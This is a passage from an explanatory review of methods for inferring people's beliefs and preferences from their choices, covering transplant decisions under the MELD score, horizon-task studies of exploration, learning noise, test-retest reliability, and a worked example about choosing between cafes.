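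In 2000, INR, a measure of blood clotting, had the least importance of the eight features. INR and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, gained importance during the 2000s, lost some towards the end of the decade, and rose steadily from 2015. These changes match the history of medical policy, although the method had no information about it. In 2002 the United States adopted the MELD score, which ranks patients mainly by INR and creatinine. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions to the score, and exception points were capped in 2015.

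This is better evidence than a good fit, because the policy dates come from outside the data. But it confirms only that the method can detect a change in decisions, which may not reflect a change in belief. A doctor who follows a new rule without agreeing with it leaves the same record as one who has learned that the rule is right. In one of Hüyük and colleagues' simulations, doctors choose by waiting time, comply with a MELD rule when it is introduced, and return to waiting time when it is withdrawn. The estimated "beliefs" shift towards the rule and then back, although the doctors have learned nothing about patients.

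Hüyük and colleagues claim to identify only how people are effectively behaving, not their real intentions. They also warn against running the method first and looking for explanations of the trends afterwards, but their explanation of the trend for bilirubin, the third component of MELD, was found that way. Its importance didn't rise until 2008, and they suggest this is because it counts for less in the score and mattered more once patients were sicker. The sample excludes everyone who never received a transplant, so it can't show how decision-makers weighed the people who died waiting.

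### Asking the people in the records

None of these estimates has been compared with what the people said they wanted, which would be the most obvious check. The detergent and prescription records contain no such statements, and the transplant analysis used only policy dates.

Some economists have used people's statements to help estimate their preferences. Ching and colleagues describe a study of computer buyers who rated each brand repeatedly before buying. If someone's ratings changed a lot after she read a magazine article, the model estimated that she trusted such articles. Ching and colleagues also describe *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* as an attempt to combine purchases with stated preferences. Another study used patients' reasons for changing drugs to separate side effects from lack of effect. A model fitted to people's statements will tend to agree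 with them, so that agreement isn't an independent test of the model. For an independent test, researchers would have to estimate tastes and beliefs from purchases alone and then use them to predict people's statements.

Asking the two detergent shoppers about their beliefs would also tell them apart, as it did with the traveller and the shower tap. Before her first wash, the cautious shopper would say that the new brand is probably as good as the old one, and the misinformed shopper would say that it is worse.

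## Exploration and error in human choices

Every learner model has to explain why people sometimes choose an option that looks worse. Erdem and Keane attribute these choices to the value of trying a brand or to random noise, and Chan and colleagues' simulated assistants often did harm when they assumed the wrong explanation. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory why real people make such choices. Three possible reasons are exploration, decision noise, and learning noise, which is an error in learning that leaves a person with a wrong estimate of what the option is worth.

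### One choice left or six

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) uses the horizon task, a game whose length varies. The player chooses between two slot machines that pay from 1 to 100 points. Each machine's average stays fixed during a game, and single payoffs vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. The player has one free choice in half of the games and six in the other half. Learning about a machine is useful only if the player has later choices to make. If plain error doesn't depend on how many choices remain, any difference between the first free choices in short and long games must come from exploration.

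An ordinary bandit game doesn't allow this comparison. Players mostly pick the machine they think is better, so they know least about the machines that look worst, and an observer can't separate the effect of low payoffs from the effect of unfamiliarity. Wilson and colleagues removed this link by dictating the first four plays of every game. In some games players had to try each machine twice, and in the rest they had to try one machine once and the other three times. The payoffs stayed on the screen, and players knew from the start how many free choices would follow.

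The uneven games measure directed exploration, which is a preference for the lesser-known machine. Playing that machine once more gives the player more information, because it cuts the standard error of the machine's average from 8 points to 5.7, compared with 4.6 to 4 for the other machine. The even games measure random exploration. Neither machine offers more information in these games, so a player who picks the one with the lower average is choosing less predictably.

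Leaving out a small term for which side of the screen she prefers, the model for the uneven games is

P(lesser-known machine) = 1 / (1 + exp((gap − α) / σ)).

The gap is how many points lower the lesser-known machine's average is than the other's. The information bonus α is how many points novelty is worth to her, and σ is her decision noise, which corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann formula.

Thirty-one Princeton students played 320 games each, and the analysis covers 30 of them. In long games they chose the lesser-known machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. The information bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30, and decision noise was larger for 28 (both p < 0.0001). Noise also fell over the six free choices of a long game, as expected if it serves exploration.

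*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains why the short games make a good baseline. Some people like or dislike unknown odds whether or not they can learn from them, and some are just erratic. Both traits affect short and long games alike, so subtracting short-game behavior from long-game behavior removes them. There is also evidence that directed and random exploration are separate processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration.

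The weak point is the assumption that plain error doesn't depend on the horizon, the number of choices left. The best possible player would have no decision noise in long or short games. Working out the best choice is also much harder with six choices left than with one, so people might make more mistakes in long games without exploring on purpose.

### Playing the same game twice

Wang and Wilson (2026) raise this possibility themselves in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, and also ask how much of the apparent randomness is really random. A player might follow a rule that the model leaves out, such as avoiding any machine that has just paid badly, and her choices would then look noisy.

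Their test was to give people the same game twice, several minutes apart, with identical dictated plays and payoffs. A player who follows a hidden rule will choose the same way both times. If she picks the lower machine purely at random with probability p, her two choices will differ with probability

2p(1 − p),

or 32% if p is 20%. Wang and Wilson recruited 80 students and excluded 15 whose choices at the end of long games were no better than guessing. The other 65 again showed more noise and more interest in the lesser-known machine in long games. Their choices differed between repeats less often than pure randomness predicts, but far more often than a fixed rule would allow.

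A model with both a rule-driven and a random component attributed about 14% of the variability to the game itself (95% interval 5% to 29%), leaving up to 86% as random. The 14% is a minimum. In simulations, the method underestimated the standard deviation of the rule-driven part by about a third, and a rough correction would raise the share to about 26%. The random part also includes anything that changed between the two games, such as where the player was looking or what she remembered from earlier games.

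Both components grew with the horizon in about the same proportion. Wang and Wilson point out that the same pattern would appear if players gave less weight to the payoffs in long games, because halving the weight on reward affects choices in the same way as doubling all the noise. An observer has to allow for this change. Suppose one machine is 12 points better, and σ is 6 in a short game and 12 in a long one. The player picks the better machine 88% of the time in the short game and 73% in the long one. If the observer measures σ in short games and applies it to long ones, they will infer a gap of 6 points from the 73%, half the true size.

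### Errors in what people remember

In 2019, Findling and colleagues proposed that many choices that look exploratory come from imprecise learning. They studied people who were learning the value of actions in a changing environment. In their account, a learner revises her estimate by a fraction η of her surprise, which is the difference between the payoff and what she expected, and a random error enters at each revision:

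new estimate = old estimate + η × surprise + error.

The error is typically a fixed fraction, ζ, of the surprise. If she expects 50 from an option and gets 70, with η and ζ both at 0.5, an exact update would give 60, but her new estimate will typically be off by about 10. If she gets 52, it will typically be off by about 1. She then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, which adds more noise.

An error in choosing affects only that choice, while an error in learning stays in the estimate and affects every later choice until new experience corrects it. A model that contains both kinds of noise can therefore use the order of the choices to separate them. Findling and colleagues concluded that learning noise causes most choices that go against the learner's best estimate. They also found that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and brief widening of the pupils predicted how much the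 learning steps varied from one trial to the next, which would be unlikely if the learning noise were only an artefact of the model.

*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* provides further evidence that noise in learning and variability in choice are distinct. It compared three conditions, one of them more volatile, in which people's choices became more variable while their learning became more precise. A single source of noise couldn't produce both changes.

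Learning noise also has a lopsided effect when people see only the payoff of what they choose. If an error makes the office worker overrate cafe B, she goes back and learns that it is worse than she thought. But if she underrates B, the mistake can last because she stops going there, as she did after her one unlucky coffee. An observer would see her steadily avoid B, which looks much more like a preference than like noise.

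The main dispute is whether these errors are random or come from following a wrong rule. *Noise in Cognition* reviews an experiment in which people combined several uncertain cues to reach an answer. Random error added with each cue explained almost all the departures from perfect reasoning, but the review notes that systematic miscalculation could explain them too.

Recent studies have found systematic departures of this kind. In principle, people should learn faster when payoffs really change and more slowly when payoffs merely scatter. The participants in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* did learn faster when payoffs changed more (p < 0.001), but scatter had no significant overall effect (p = 0.43). When payoffs were otherwise stable, more scatter made them learn faster instead of more slowly (p = 0.031). *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors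 and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* reports that the fraction η changes with the size of the surprise. An observer whose model holds η fixed will count these patterns as learning noise, even though a better model of the learner could predict them.

### The same people six weeks later

To correct for someone's exploration, an observer would need a measure of it that is stable over time. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the horizon task and two other bandit games to 175 people twice, six weeks apart. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the differences between people that persists from one session to the next.

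| Game | What Wilson and colleagues call random exploration, or its nearest equivalent | Directed exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Two-armed bandit with drifting payoffs | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs | 0.47 | 0.51 |

If a measure has a reliability of 0.11, someone who scores one standard deviation above average in the first session is expected to score only about a tenth of a standard deviation above average in the second. The horizon task is the least reliable partly because its scores are differences between short and long games, and subtracting one noisy number from another leaves mostly noise. The proportion of trials on which a person switched options was more reliable than any model parameter (0.56 to 0.69).

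The group results were also less stable than the earlier studies suggest. Directed exploration appeared in both sessions of the horizon task, but random exploration appeared only in the first (0.74, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.35) and not in the second (−0.07, from −0.86 to 0.71). The second interval ends just below the first estimate, but the two intervals overlap, so the second session did not confirm the effect but is not clear evidence against it. Wang and Wilson found clear random exploration in a single session.

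People who explored more in one game did not reliably explore more in another. Scores for directed exploration in the horizon task correlated at only 0.12 and 0.17 with those in the other games. In the four-armed game, people on average avoided the options they were unsure about. When Witte and colleagues simplified the models, they found two general tendencies across the games, but both correlated strongly with working memory. This fits the idea that exploration scores in these games partly reflect how accurately people keep track of payoffs.

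This ambiguity affects how researchers describe whole groups. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning develops with age, reports that one of the more consistent differences between age groups is in β, which may reflect either exploration or decision noise.

### One coffee, three explanations

Suppose the office worker rates her coffees out of 100. She has been to cafe A three times, with an average rating of 60, and to cafe B once, with a rating of 52. The observer knows all this. On the fifth day she orders from B.

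If she is exploring, her order shows that the chance to learn about B is worth more than 8 points to her. The order is evidence that she is uncertain about B and expects to buy more coffee here, but it doesn't mean that she likes B more than her rating suggested.

Suppose that she isn't exploring and that a random error with a standard deviation of 8 enters the comparison. She then orders from B 16% of the time, whether the error arises in choosing or in learning. If it arises in choosing, the observer learns nothing new about her from the order. Her estimates are still 60 and 52, and she is as likely as before to order from A tomorrow.

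If the error arose in learning, she ordered from B because she remembers it as better. The observer should average over the errors large enough to produce this order and conclude that she now rates B about 4 points above A, although her actual experience put it 8 points below. Because the order reflects this distorted estimate, an observer who wants to help her should trust her past ratings over her present choice.

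The three explanations predict different behaviour if the observer can change the situation:

| Why she ordered from B | The order fails and she has to place it again | It is her last day in the office | The observer asks which cafe she thinks is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | B | A | A |
| Decision noise | A, 84% of the time | A, 84% of the time | A |
| Learning noise | B | B | B |

No single column separates all three explanations. Whether she repeats the order distinguishes decision noise from the other two, and the last day distinguishes exploration from learning noise. She is about six times as likely to order from B twice under learning noise (16%) as under decision noise (2.5%).

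An experiment that repeats a choice to measure its randomness has to leave out the learning that came before it. Wang and Wilson repeated the dictated plays as well as the choice, so a person could make different errors in reading or averaging the payoffs in the two games, and these would be counted as random noise under their method. Repeating only the choice avoids this problem, but a person who remembers her first choice may make it again.

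The last-day comparison needs its own control. In the horizon task, players learn how many choices they will have before they see any payoffs, and they may study the payoffs less carefully in long games because they will get more chances. Learning noise would then depend on the horizon and look like exploration. An experimenter could prevent this by announcing the length of the game only after the fourth payoff. Any difference between short and long games would then have to arise when players choose.

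Asking her which cafe is better would be the most direct test, but it can't separate exploration from decision noise, and people may adjust their answers to justify what they have just done. Another test would be to show her the payoffs of both options after every choice. She would then learn nothing extra by trying the worse one, so any odd choices that remained would be errors.

Response times can help explain why people's choices are noisy. In one standard model, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold. Their choices become erratic either because they set the threshold low and decide hastily or because the payoffs only weakly influence the evidence. Wang and Wilson report that earlier work using response times attributed most of the extra variability in long games to the payoffs having a weaker influence. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*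 instead links older adults' reduced random exploration to the threshold.

Even to recognise that her order was odd, the observer had to know how she had rated the earlier coffees. A film service that sees only what people watch can't tell which choices go against their experience. It could still look for natural changes in the horizon, for example by comparing what subscribers watch in their first month with what they watch after deciding to cancel. This comparison would be imperfect because people who are about to leave know the catalogue better than newcomers and may be leaving because it disappointed them.
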